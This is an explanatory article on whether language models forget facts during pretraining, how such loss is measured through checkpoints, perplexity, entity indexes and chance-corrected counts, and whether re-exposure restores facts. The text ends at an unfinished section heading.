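# Forgetting of facts during language model pretraining, and whether re-exposure restores them

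## What does it mean for a language model to forget a fact during pretraining?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of its development, the network works through a very large body of text, adjusting itself to predict that text better and learning facts along the way. A fact here means a link between a subject and an answer that anyone can check with a short question, such as a band and the club where it first played. The model also misses many facts, including some that its training text states repeatedly, and researchers often call these misses forgetting.

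In the strict sense, a language model has forgotten a fact when measurements show that it could produce the fact at one point in training and cannot produce it later. A wrong answer from a finished model shows only that it cannot produce the fact now. It also doesn't show whether the information is gone from the network, because a model can retain a fact and still fail to produce it when asked.

This research tries to explain why language models fail to recall facts from their training data. According to Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, every mainstream model has seen Wikipedia several times, yet Llama 3.1 8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta, answered only 7.4% of 3,449 obscure questions whose answers are in it. This figure doesn't estimate how much of Wikipedia a small model lacks, because the test's makers looked for questions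 that models get wrong. Somewhat larger models also have trouble with obscure facts. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists ten open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters, all of which score between 27% and 37% on PopQA, a question set dominated by rarely mentioned facts.

### How pretraining works

Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model has billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which it uses to compute a probability for each possible next token from the tokens before it. Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and calculates, for every weight, the direction and size of the change that would have made that token more probable. The full list of these changes is the gradient. Each gradient step averages the gradient over a batch of text and changes all the weights slightly,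 and training then repeats the step on the next batch.

Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because Ettinger and colleagues published its data, code and every saved version. The seven-billion-weight model was pretrained on 5.93 trillion tokens, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026). Pretraining ended at step 1,413,814, according to the list of saved versions in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026). One step therefore averaged about 4.2 million tokens, and a 130-token paragraph made up roughly 1/32,000 of the tokens in its step.

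Developers shuffle the training documents, so a page about lighthouses may share its batch with computer code and a physics paper, and the model usually sees each document about once. *SwaFlow* (2026), a project that trains on the Olmo 3 mix, reports that the mix contains 6.35 trillion tokens and that no source repeats within the first 4 trillion. Wikipedia accounts for 2.7 billion of the 6.35 trillion tokens, or 0.04%.

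"About once" applies to documents, but the same fact can appear in an encyclopedia article, a dozen copies of that article and a news story. Ettinger and colleagues also note that a data mix may deliberately repeat text from the underlying pool. Some training runs make several passes over the data. Developers typically tune their recipes for a single pass, as *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) observes, but *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) found that four or six passes over web text gave the lowest error for models that had only 2.5 distinct tokens per weight. The smaller Olmo 3 had far more, around 850 per weight.

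Forgetting can be detected by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved during training. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, trained small models on Wikipedia alone and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, so they could ask successive versions of the same model the same questions. They counted a fact as learned once the model answered at least one question about it correctly, and as forgotten if the model failed on it 20,000 steps later.

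After pretraining, a language model without a search tool can answer only from its weights, which take up far less space than the training text. Seven billion weights at two bytes each fill 14 gigabytes, while the Olmo pretraining text takes up 23.7 terabytes, about 1,700 times as much. The model cannot store a full copy of the text, and it has to use the same weights for every fact, every language and all of grammar.

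### One task, then another

In 1989, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated the problem with shared weights in a small network. They taught it 17 "ones" sums (1+1 through 9+1 and 1+2 through 1+9) until it got all of them right, then taught it the 17 "twos" sums, which did not contradict the ones. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within one to five rounds of practice on the twos. After five more rounds it was 1%, and by round 15 it was 0%.

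Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss of well-learned material in networks that studied items one after another. He also found that further learning could make a network worse at telling studied items from new ones. These effects came to be called catastrophic forgetting, or catastrophic interference. The word "catastrophic" contrasts them with human forgetting. In a classic experiment that French describes, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, then learned new adjectives for the same syllables, and gradually forgot the first pairs.

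French blames the single set of shared weights, the same feature that lets a network generalise. A little mathematics shows how. Write ℓ for the log probability that the model gives to a fact's correct answer, L for the prediction error on the current batch, and η for the size of the step. A plain gradient step changes ℓ by approximately −η ∇ℓ · ∇L, where ∇ stands for the gradient and the dot multiplies the two lists weight by weight and adds up the products. If the batch restates the fact, reducing the error means raising ℓ, so the sum is negative and ℓ goes up. If the batch is about something else, the sum can land on either side of zero, and the fact gains or loses a little by accident. A fact that the model has just learned has more to lose than to gain from accidents. (Real training adds momentum, which spreads the effect of one batch over some dozens of later steps, but the principle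 is the same.)

In that early period, networks that seemed to have lost everything could sometimes relearn it very quickly, which suggests that something had survived. McRae and Hetherington, whose work French also reviews, found that the interference disappeared when a network had first trained on a random sample from a highly structured domain, because new examples then resembled old ones and did little damage. Language has plenty of structure of this kind, but no regularity predicts who designed a particular lighthouse, and language models tend to miss facts like this.

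### Pretraining has no switch of task

The addition experiment switched from the ones to the twos at a definite point, but a shuffled corpus has no such switch. Liao, Xie and colleagues (2024) point out in *Exploring Forgetting in Large Language Model Pre-Training* that earlier work on forgetting mostly concerned these shifts from one kind of data to another, and that few people had looked for forgetting within a single mixed stream. One reason to expect less forgetting there is that every batch of four million tokens contains verbs, commas and common knowledge, so the model rehearses those constantly.

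Suppose that a handful of pages in the corpus state an invented fact, that an engineer named Ilse Brandvold designed the lighthouse on the island of Skarvoy. The last of these pages comes up at step 400,000 of a training run as long as Olmo 3's. About a million more steps follow, covering more than four trillion tokens, and none of them mentions Brandvold. Each of those steps changes the weights that the model's recall of her name depends on.

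The most direct evidence on what happens after a model sees a fact comes from *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* by Chang, Park and colleagues (2024). They resumed pretraining from checkpoints of an earlier OLMo model, using the original data, and inserted passages about fictional people and events into some batches. The log probability of the right answers jumped after each insertion, then fell as training continued on ordinary text. Chang and colleagues conclude that a model acquires a fact through many small gains, each of which later training partly dilutes. On this account, a model continually forgets and relearns facts during pretraining, and whether it can recall a given fact at the end depends on the balance between the two. Because the facts were fictional and inserted on a schedule, the experiment is better evidence for this mechanism than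 for how many real facts models forget this way.

### Four histories behind one wrong answer

When asked who designed the Skarvoy lighthouse, the finished model gives the wrong name. At least four training histories could produce this error, and they lead to different predictions about the effect of re-exposure (training again on text that states the missing fact).

The model may never have learned the fact. Each mention would have raised Brandvold's probability slightly, but the gain would have faded before the next mention, so no checkpoint would have answered correctly. Chang and colleagues propose a learnability threshold: if the gap between mentions is too long, the model never learns the fact, however long pretraining lasts. Limited capacity could have the same effect. According to research summarised in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*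 (2026), the number of facts a model can store grows in proportion to its number of weights, and frequent facts take priority when weights are scarce. Re-exposure should then take about as much training as teaching a new fact, and repeating the original sparse schedule should fail again. If capacity was the problem, learning Brandvold may displace another fact.

The model may instead have learned the fact and lost it. In that case, a checkpoint from shortly after step 400,000 would output "Brandvold" and one from near the end would not. If the later updates left a trace of the fact, re-exposure should restore it with less training than a new fact needs. If they overwrote it completely, relearning it should take as much training as learning a new fact, and the old checkpoint would be the only evidence that the model ever had it. Either way, the fact would presumably fade again once ordinary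 training resumed.

Another possibility is that the weights do hold the fact but the question fails to bring it out. The model completes the opening of the original article with Brandvold's name, but doesn't give the name when asked directly. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) give a real example in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. A model can correctly answer where Oasis played their first gig (the Boardwalk club) and still fail when asked which famous band played its first gig there. They argue that a missing fact calls for a bigger model or more text about it, whereas a fact that is present but out of reach calls for training in how to use what the model already holds. If they are right, showing the model the lighthouse article again should help little, since it can already complete the article. Training on questions and fresh wordings should help more, and so might letting the model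 reason before it answers.

The damage may also have happened after pretraining. The smaller Olmo 3 was then trained on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, followed by 50 billion tokens of long documents and some 45 billion tokens of post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. These stages add up to only about 3% of the pretraining total, but the material changes abruptly, much as it did in the addition experiment. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that finetuning, which is further training on a chosen set of data, can degrade what a model learned in pretraining.

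Even then, the fact may not really be lost. In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) finetuned a small model on invented biographies of new people. Its recall of one set of older biographies collapsed, partly recovered although those biographies never reappeared, and only later declined for good. If something like this happened to the lighthouse fact, the last pretraining checkpoint still outputs Brandvold's name, and very little re-exposure should be enough. The re-exposure might not even have to mention her. Palit and colleagues cite earlier work in which brief training on a few old examples reversed this kind of forgetting.

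These histories can overlap, since a fact may partly fade and also become harder to retrieve. Whether a fact counts as "never learned" or "learned, then lost" also depends on the test. Gottesman and colleagues count a fact as learned after one correct answer. Calderon and colleagues say that a model knows a fact only if it usually answers four different questions about it correctly, two of them in the reverse direction. The same fact could therefore count as forgotten by the first standard and as never known by the second.

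Researchers sometimes conclude that a model forgot a fact without showing that it ever learned it. Liao and colleagues take poor answers about facts in the pretraining data as a sign of forgetting, but a model that had never learned those facts would answer just as poorly. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, are more careful but face the same problem. They matched questions to the published corpus of OLMo 2 and proposed dividing the facts that the model had seen but answered incorrectly by the strength of the signals inside the network. They interpret strong signals as latent knowledge and weak signals as weight-level erasure, meaning that training purged the information. Yet half of the groups they compare consist of entities that appear exactly once in the corpus. For such an entity, a weak signal fits "never learned" at least as well as "erased", and distinguishing the two would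 require earlier checkpoints.

Retraining can be similarly misleading, because enough repetition would teach the Skarvoy fact to a model that had never seen it. A fact's return after re-exposure is therefore compatible with every one of these histories. The useful evidence is how much text the model needs to recover the fact, whether the original wording is enough, and how long the fact then lasts. In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, Zhou (2026) argues that a partly forgotten fact and a never-learned one can look alike before retraining but respond differently once it starts, and he bases an experiment on this difference. His facts were synthetic and faded during finetuning, so facts that fade over a million steps of pretraining may behave differently.

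## How can one detect that a fact from the training data is missing?

The easiest check is to measure how well the model still predicts text it was trained on. Researchers usually do this with perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction error per token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. This check needs no questions or answer key, but it is nearly useless for finding lost facts, because only one or two of the many tokens in a passage carry the fact.

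### How a lost fact hides in an average

Take a 100-token passage about the Skarvoy lighthouse in which a single token names the designer. The error on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, and its unit is the nat. Suppose that between two checkpoints the model gets slightly better at English, so that the error on each of the other 99 tokens falls by 0.03 nats. This is a tiny gain, about what it takes to raise a probability from 0.500 to 0.515. Over the same period, the probability of the designer's name drops from 0.5 to 0.05, which raises the error on that token by ln(0.5/0.05), or 2.30 nats. The error on the whole passage changes by

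2.30 − 99 × 0.03 = −0.67 nats,

or −0.0067 nats per token. A perplexity of 20.00 would fall to 19.87. The average has improved, although the model is now ten times less likely to name the designer. Gains on just 77 ordinary tokens would have covered the loss.

Counting right and wrong predictions has the same weakness. Next-token accuracy, which researchers write as M(f), is the share of positions at which the model's most probable token is the actual next token. If the designer's name stops being the top choice, the model loses one position in 100, but accuracy still rises if the model now correctly predicts one comma and one preposition that it used to miss.

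Liao and colleagues first looked for forgetting by training GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on 490 million tokens and then measuring its perplexity on samples from every stage of the run. If the model had forgotten the early text, its perplexity should have been higher there than on the late text, but it was about the same throughout. They concluded that forgetting either had not happened or did not show up in perplexity. The model may also have learned too few facts to have many to forget. Its perplexity was around 300, so it had barely learned to write English. A smaller model that they later trained on far more text had a perplexity of 26 on passages containing names.

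### Testing names instead of every token

Their next experiment was meant to magnify any loss. They trained a GPT-2 model with about 100 million weights on dataset A, then on a larger dataset B. A was either OpenWebText (8 billion tokens) or a 13-billion-token sample of the Pile, and B was a 49-billion-token sample of SlimPajama. All three are general-purpose text collections, so the switch from A to B is much milder than the switch from one set of sums to another. Every 1,000 steps during training on B, they tested the model on a random 0.1% of A.

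Perplexity on A kept falling throughout training on B, with little change at the switch. Next-token accuracy fluctuated at the switch and then rose. By both measures, the model was improving on text it was no longer training on, presumably because training on 49 billion more tokens of ordinary prose improves prediction of ordinary prose in general.

Liao and colleagues then proposed two measures that concentrate on entities, meaning named things such as people, places and organisations:

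- **M_ex** tests whether the model can produce the name. The researchers give the model the 32 tokens that come just before an entity in the training text and let it write 32 more, always choosing the most probable token. M_ex is the share of passages in which the name appears anywhere in the output.
- **M_in** tests whether the model can continue from the name. Here the 32 tokens of input end with the entity, and the model again writes 32 more. M_in is the share of those tokens that match the original text, position by position.

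Both measures use the original wording as the prompt, so a model could pass them and still fail a direct question.

M_in and M_ex are also crude measures. M_in is an average over tokens, so it dilutes a factual error as perplexity does, though less. One of the paper's examples has the Amazon rainforest "known as the Earth's lungs", and a model that writes "known as the Moon's lungs" scores 0.8 because four of the five words match. M_ex can be too generous, as in another example where a garbled sentence about the Statue of Liberty gets full marks because it ends with "the United States". More often it is too strict, since the 32 tokens before a name may fit hundreds of names. The same small model, trained on a shuffled mixture of A and B, scored about 0.5% on M_ex, but its next-token accuracy on the same entity passages was 41%. A fall from earlier success on M_ex is therefore better evidence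 that a fact is missing than a single failure, which means very little.

When training switched to B, all four measures worsened on passages from A that mention chosen entities. Perplexity and next-token accuracy then partly recovered, while M_ex and M_in stayed low and recovered only slowly.

The way they chose the passages guaranteed part of this result. They kept entities that were in the more frequent half in A and the less frequent half in B, so training on B gave the model little rehearsal of them. They also kept only passages on which the model scored 1 on M_ex at the end of A. The score therefore started at 100% and could only go down. The test included passages that the model had barely got right but excluded those it had barely missed, so almost any change to the weights would have lowered the score. A balanced count would also include the passages that the model failed at the end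 of A and got right during B.

A further experiment avoided the change of dataset. After one pass over the training data, the researchers trained the model several times on selected entity passages, then resumed training on data from the same source. The scores still dropped markedly, so a change in the kind of text cannot be the only cause. However, the repeated training had raised scores on those passages well above the level that ordinary training reaches, so some of the drop may be a return to normal. The experiments are strong evidence that perplexity does not reveal losses of this kind, but they are a poor guide to how large the losses are, particularly for models with tens or hundreds of times as many weights.

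*Studying Memorization Dynamics in Large Language Models Across Pre-Training* tracks memorisation across the training checkpoints of a larger model, the 13-billion-weight OLMo 2. It separately measures the likelihood that the model assigns to a training sequence and whether the model writes out the rest when given the opening words. Memorisation rose with repetition and strongly favoured recent data. However, the study tests memory of verbatim text, and a model can lose the exact wording of a page while keeping the facts on it.

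### Finding where the corpus states a fact

A wrong answer indicates a missing training fact only if the training text stated the fact. Researchers usually check this with exact string search. Programs such as Infini-gram and WIMBD index a corpus of billions or trillions of tokens and find every occurrence of a given string.

People rarely write the full name twice, however. In an example from Gottesman and colleagues, a search for "Buffalo Bills", the American football team, misses sentences that call the team "Buffalo", "the Bills" or "the team". Searching for "Buffalo" alone also returns sentences about the city and the animal. In their tests, searching for every known alias did worse than searching for the main name only, because aliases can be ambiguous too. For example, "City of Light" is an alias of the city of Buffalo but also a nickname for Paris.

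Both kinds of error distort the study of forgetting. If the search misses most mentions of a fact, a common fact looks rare, and a researcher may attribute the model's failure to state it to that apparent rarity. If the search returns pages about something else, a rare fact looks common, and a researcher may conclude that the model forgot something it had little chance to learn.

Gottesman and colleagues indexed the training data of their small Wikipedia models by entity instead of by string. The index labels spans of text with the entity's unique identifier in Wikidata, a public database. The labels come from three sources. Wikipedia's own hyperlinks are the most reliable, but editors usually link only the first mention on a page. An entity-linking program covers later mentions by comparing the context of a name with descriptions of the candidate entities. A coreference program groups all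 the phrases in a document that refer to the same thing, such as "the team" and "Buffalo Bills". The software processes each document whole before cutting it into training chunks, so it can trace "Allen" on its own in the second chunk to the quarterback Josh Allen in the first. The index covers 3.6 billion tokens, more than 7 million entities and 400 million mentions, and it shows which training steps contained which entity.

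The researchers tested the index on 1,000 entities, using another language model to judge whether each retrieved chunk mentioned the entity. Precision, the share of retrieved chunks that did, stayed at 97% or more however many chunks they retrieved. It fell to 84% for a case-sensitive search on the main name, and to 27% for a search that ignored case and included aliases. The index also found more correct chunks than each string search for 66% to 80% of the entities. A manual check of 112 mentions found three errors. In one, the index had linked "March Ahead", the slogan of a Bangladeshi political movement, to *Happy End*, a musical from 1929.

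The index may miss mentions even though its precision is high, and indirect mentions are the hardest to check. Removing the coreference source made little difference to the results, partly because the judge could not tell whom a "his" referred to without the earlier part of the page. The researchers count a chunk as evidence for a fact if it mentions both the subject and the answer, even if it does not state the fact. The number of such chunks tracked the model's accuracy better than Wikipedia page views did, but a chunk that names both Brandvold and Skarvoy may only report that she spent her summers there.

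The other limit is computation. Entity linking and coreference resolution took eight high-end GPUs five days for 3.6 billion tokens. At that rate, the 5.93 trillion tokens of Olmo 3 would take about 66,000 GPU-days, more than most university groups can run, though a large laboratory could. Most studies of full-size models therefore still use string search, despite its errors.

### Wrong answers that are not losses

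Even if the corpus clearly states a fact and an early checkpoint answered correctly, a later checkpoint that fails to answer correctly may still retain the fact.

Near ties between answers are one common reason a fact appears to be lost. Suppose a model always gives its most probable answer, and "Brandvold" has a probability of 0.31 while a rival surname has 0.30. A slight shift in the weights can then produce a wrong answer while the model's knowledge of the lighthouse is practically unchanged. Gottesman and colleagues counted how often answers flipped between right and wrong across six checkpoints, spaced 100,000 steps apart. The more often an answer had flipped, the more easily a false statement in the prompt could make the final model change it, which suggests that the model held these facts weakly all along. Anyone who compares just two checkpoints will record some of these flips as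 learning and others as forgetting.

Log probability helps here because it measures how much less likely the answer has become, not just whether it is still the model's top answer. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model went through twenty successive rounds of training on new facts. Some facts taught by repeating one sentence failed the accuracy checks at the end, but the sentences stating those facts kept a median of 69% of the log-probability gain from the original training.

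Measured accuracy also depends on how the question is worded. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), a study of models trained on English and Persian, accuracy for the same model differed by up to 5.2 points between question templates. Testing an early checkpoint with one template and a late checkpoint with another could therefore show a five-point loss even if the model's knowledge had not changed.

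Using the same prompt for both models can also be unfair. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared general Qwen2.5 models with versions that their developer had trained further on code. With a chat-style prompt, the code models seemed to have forgotten a great deal. A code model might answer a question about a US president and then start writing a program, which made its answer hard to extract. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt to show the expected format considerably reduced the measured forgetting.

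A more reliable test is to ask the model the same question with several different prompts. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) uses SLiCK, a grading scheme from earlier work in which the model answers each question several times, with different, randomly chosen examples in the prompt. A fact is "HighlyKnown" if the model always answers correctly and "Unknown" if it never does, with two grades in between. A fall from HighlyKnown to Unknown is much stronger evidence that the model has lost a fact than one wrong answer, because a near tie between answers or an awkward prompt is unlikely to cause it.

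A model can seem to have forgotten a fact when the fact has changed over time. Web corpora collect pages written over many years, so they may name three mayors of the same town. A model that names the current mayor has not necessarily forgotten the previous one, but its answer will be marked wrong if the answer key is old. Gottesman and colleagues largely avoid this problem by training on a single snapshot of Wikipedia, which minimizes contradictions. With ordinary web text, researchers have to choose facts that cannot change, such as who designed a lighthouse, or put a date in the question.

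### Correcting for guesses

A model that knows nothing scores about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options. If a model guesses right before some stage of training and wrong after it, it appears to have forgotten a fact it never knew. The same can happen with open questions that have only a few likely answers, such as a question about a person's religion.

Harmon and colleagues studied what post-training does to knowledge from pretraining. They compare a model's answers to each question before and after a stage of training, because a drop in overall accuracy doesn't show how many answers the model lost. Forgetting, F, is the share of all questions that the model answered correctly before and wrongly after. Backward transfer, BT, is the share that went from wrong to right. The drop in accuracy equals F − BT, so a fall from 80% to 70% could mean that the model forgot the answers to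 10% of the questions and learned none, or that it forgot 25% and learned 15%. Perplexity cannot reveal a lost name for much the same reason, since it is also an average.

To remove the guesses, they assume that the model either knows an answer or picks one of the k options at random. Random picks are wrong (k − 1)/k of the time, so a model with accuracy a must have made (1 − a)/(k − 1) lucky guesses. They multiply the lucky guesses before training by the error rate after it to estimate how many right-to-wrong changes chance alone would cause:

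F_chance = (1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

Chance-adjusted forgetting is F − F_chance, or zero if that is negative. Suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, and 10% of the answers go from right to wrong (F). Lucky guesses made up 0.20/3, or 6.7%, of the earlier answers. Multiplying that by the later error rate of 30% gives an F_chance of 2%, so adjusted forgetting is 8%. (The paper gives about 6% for this example, but its formula gives 8%.) The model could have forgotten at most 80% minus the lucky guesses, or 73.3%.

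The correction is probably too small. If training changes nothing and a model with 80% accuracy guesses again on the questions whose answers it has not learned, three quarters of its earlier lucky guesses will now be wrong. Those lucky guesses made up 6.7% of all answers, so 5% of all answers go from right to wrong. The formula removes only 6.7% × 20%, or 1.3%, because it applies the error rate for all questions to guesses, which are wrong more often. The remaining 3.7% would be counted as forgetting, although the model forgot nothing.

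The problem is smaller for real models because they do not guess independently each time. INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-weight model that the authors believe hardly changed from its starting point, showed adjusted forgetting of 1.3% and backward transfer of 1.4%. These figures roughly indicate the noise for a large, accurate model. Some of that noise must come from the test procedure, which samples answers with some randomness instead of always choosing the most probable token.

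### Losses that come after pretraining

Many published tests of missing facts use finished assistants, which have had several more stages of training after pretraining. Harmon and colleagues used 12 public benchmarks to examine almost 30 combinations of model and training. This table shows some of their chance-adjusted results as percentages of all questions.

| Further training | Models (billions of weights) | Forgetting | Backward transfer |
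|---|---|---|---|
| More pretraining, on code | Qwen2.5-Coder (3 to 32) | 6.4–8.0 | 4.2–6.2 |
| More pretraining, on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math (7) | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 (3 to 32) | 6.7–8.5 | 8.2–11.0 |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 (8) | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Reasoning training from the base model | QwQ (32) | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| Reasoning training on little data, from an assistant | s1.1 (7 to 32) | 3.9–7.7 | 6.2–9.1 |
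| Reasoning training on much data, from an assistant | OpenMath2 (8) | 28.8 | 4.2 |

Most of the losses are moderate, and larger models generally lose less. During instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, the model often gains about as many answers as it loses. The gains are mainly in mathematics, and the losses are mainly in two groups of tasks labeled "Culture" and "Knowledge". In Llama 3.1, the loss in Culture reached 25%. Neither group tests only knowledge of facts, because Culture consists of two tasks, on sports and on film recommendations, while Knowledge combines general-knowledge questions with counting objects and reading short stories.

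Part of the measured loss reflects changes in how models answer rather than lost knowledge. Some models that had trained heavily on code put their answers inside Python programs, or gave a number where the test expected a letter. Harmon and colleagues warn that a model may fail to produce an answer it still stores, and that gains may likewise reflect better access to old knowledge. *CapTrack* (2026), which covers models of up to 80 billion weights, also found that drift affected robustness and default behaviour as well as knowledge, with instruction tuning causing the strongest drift. Preference optimisation, a later stage that trains a model towards answers people prefer, partly recovered some of the lost abilities.

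A researcher who has only the released assistant cannot tell whether it lost a fact during pretraining or during one of these stages. Testing for loss during pretraining requires the last pretraining checkpoint. The prompt has to include a few examples because that model has not yet been trained to answer questions.

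## Do models lose facts they once knew while pretraining continues?

Models do lose facts they once knew as pretraining continues, although the clearest counts come from small models. Gottesman and colleagues used their entity index to follow individual facts through ordinary training, without inserting anything into the text. They trained twelve models on Wikipedia, in sizes of 170 million, 600 million and 1 billion weights, each for one, two, four or six passes over the 3.6 billion tokens. They tested a 1-billion-weight model on PopQA every 20,000 steps. These models had not been trained to answer questions, so the researchers turned each question into an unfinished sentence for the model to complete, such as "Funny or Die Presents airs on the TV network".

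### Gains and losses between checkpoints

An interval of 20,000 steps covers a little under a fifth of the corpus. For each interval, Gottesman and colleagues looked only at facts whose subject and answer appeared together in at least one chunk of that interval's text. They defined a fact's frequency as the number of such chunks, and counted how many of these facts the model had learned or forgotten by the end of the interval.

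The model learned and forgot a larger share of the facts that appeared more often. It forgot 5.2% of the facts that appeared in more than 1,000 chunks, and it learned 8% of the rarest facts, which appeared in 1 to 10 chunks. Because learning rose with frequency, the model presumably learned more of the most frequent facts than it forgot. Still, it is odd that forgetting was highest among the most repeated facts.

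Part of the explanation may be that a model can only forget what it knows. The trained models answered about 66% of PopQA questions correctly when the subject and answer often appear together, but only 7.4% of all PopQA questions. If a model knows two thirds of a group of facts, losing 5.2% of the group means losing about 8% of what it knew. If it knows only 5% of a group, forgetting everything it knew means losing 5% of the group. Rare facts, once learned, could therefore be much easier to forget than frequent ones, and models would still lose a larger percentage of the frequent group.

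The model learned and forgot facts throughout training. It learned the largest share of facts in the last 20,000 steps, when the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was lowest. The timing varied with the kind of fact. Learning peaked between steps 80,000 and 100,000 for questions about countries, and between 60,000 and 80,000 for questions about religion. The model did poorly throughout on some other relations, such as who wrote a film's screenplay.

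### Why well-covered facts disappear

A fact that appears in more than 1,000 chunks over 20,000 steps comes up, on average, at least once every 20 steps. The model lost some of these facts while they were still appearing in its training text, so a long gap between mentions cannot be the reason.

Gottesman and colleagues suggest that a model may learn less from text that mentions a fact indirectly, for example by calling Donald Trump "the 47th president" or "he". For each fact, they calculated the share of relevant training steps in which the text named both the subject and the answer explicitly. For facts with 10 to 1,000 chunks, this share was slightly higher when the model answered correctly than when it did not. The difference was larger for facts with more than 1,000 chunks. There was no difference for the rarest facts, because every mention of them was explicit.

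This is decent evidence that explicit mentions go with better recall, but weaker evidence about why models forget, because it compares right answers with wrong ones rather than facts the model kept with facts it lost. Facts with mostly indirect mentions may also differ in other ways, such as involving entities that are hard to tell apart. Gottesman and colleagues call for an experiment that replaces indirect mentions with names and measures the effect.

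Two other causes seem at least as likely. First, a chunk can contain both a subject and its answer without stating the fact, so 1,000 such chunks may state it far fewer than 1,000 times. Second, famous subjects also appear beside many wrong answers of the right type. Texts about France constantly mention Paris, but they also mention Lyon and Marseille, which compete with Paris when the model has to name a French city.

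Another experiment with the same models suggests that most of the frequent facts become harder to override as training continues. The researchers put a false statement, such as "The capital of France is Rome", before the question and recorded whether the model gave the false answer. After 10,000 steps it did so 58% to 78% of the time. After roughly one pass over the corpus, the model was much harder to mislead about facts whose subject and answer often appeared together. For weakly associated facts, resistance rose, partly fell in the middle of training and then rose again. Forgetting therefore seems to affect a minority of frequent facts.

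### How many of the losses are real?

Some of the answers counted as forgotten must have been guesses. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025), which also tracks facts through models trained on Wikipedia, notes that related text can let a model make educated guesses. Gottesman and colleagues do not correct for such guesses.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that the model firmly knows 60% of the most frequent facts and guesses at the other 40%, with a success rate of 15%. Its accuracy is then 60% + 6% = 66%, about what the researchers measured. If it guessed afresh at every test, the share of all facts that went from right to wrong in each interval would be

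0.40 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 5.1%,

almost exactly the reported loss, although the model had forgotten nothing. An equal share would go from wrong to right. Real models do not guess afresh, because the same weights and prompt tend to produce the same guess, and the weights change only gradually. The true contribution of guessing is therefore smaller than this, but the published counts cannot rule out that it is substantial.

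*Time Course MechInterp* (2025) tracked facts through 40 checkpoints of OLMo-7B, covering the first 838 billion tokens of training, and in the finished model. For facts whose answer is a name, the right name was among the model's top candidates fairly early in training, but the model did not yet rank it first. Many facts may therefore spend a long time nearly tied with other answers, so that a small change in the weights flips the model's answer.

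The counts also compare only neighbouring tests, so a fact that disappears and comes back adds one to the losses and one to the gains. A more reliable count would treat a fact as lost only if the model answered correctly at several checkpoints in a row and then failed at several in a row, preferably on more than one wording of the question. That would probably lower the 5.2%, but nobody can tell by how much without the individual answers.

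### Passages that fade although the data stay the same

Guessing is much less of a problem when researchers choose the material and train the model on it themselves. In the experiment described earlier, Liao and colleagues gave a small GPT-2 model extra training on selected passages, then returned it to ordinary text from the same source. They also varied the number of extra passes and the difficulty of the passages, judging difficulty by how often the model could produce the entity from the words before it.

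Passages given more extra training passes scored higher at first, but scores then fell in every group. As ordinary training continued, the passages with fewer extra passes tended to catch up. Only very intensive training left a lasting advantage, which was larger for easier passages. The researchers compare these results with a 1972 experiment in which 180 students saw magazine advertisements and later tried to recall the brand names. Students who had seen the advertisements more times forgot more slowly.

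The convergence of the curves suggests that much of the fall is a return to normal after cramming, not a loss of facts the model learned during ordinary pretraining. Spaced practice worked better than 100 passes at once and took less compute. When the researchers gave the harder passages five extra passes every 1,000 steps, the scores dropped after each session, but both the peaks and the troughs rose over time.

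The idea that early examples fade in a single mixed stream of training data goes back at least to Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*. They worked on privacy, and counted an example as forgotten when an attacker could no longer tell that it had been in the training data. They inserted one batch of random token sequences, some repeated up to 100 times, into the training of a language model with 110 million weights. They measured exposure, which is based on how far the true sequence ranks above other possible sequences and is about 1 for a sequence the model has never seen. The inserted sequences reached about 2 and fell back to 1 within 10,000 steps. Image and speech models showed the same pattern, and repeated examples took longer to forget.

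Examples that seemed forgotten remained detectable to an attacker who knew the exact order of the training data. In a test on a small image classifier, this attacker could retrace the training with and without an example, compare the results with the actual model, and identify examples with 97% accuracy after 95 more passes over the data. The example still had some effect on the weights, but an attacker without this knowledge could not separate it from the effects of everything else. This matters just as much for facts, because a fact that a test cannot detect may still have left a trace in the weights. Random sequences are an extreme case, though, since no other text repeats them.

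*Hubble* (2025), a set of models built for research on memorisation, shows a similar decline for natural text. The project inserted Wikipedia passages into the training data 256 times each and tested checkpoints every 2,000 steps. Memorisation of the passages rose during the insertions, peaked after the last copy and then decayed. At the end of training, models trained on the passages only early recalled them less well than models trained on them late.

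### Why a finished model can hide the decline

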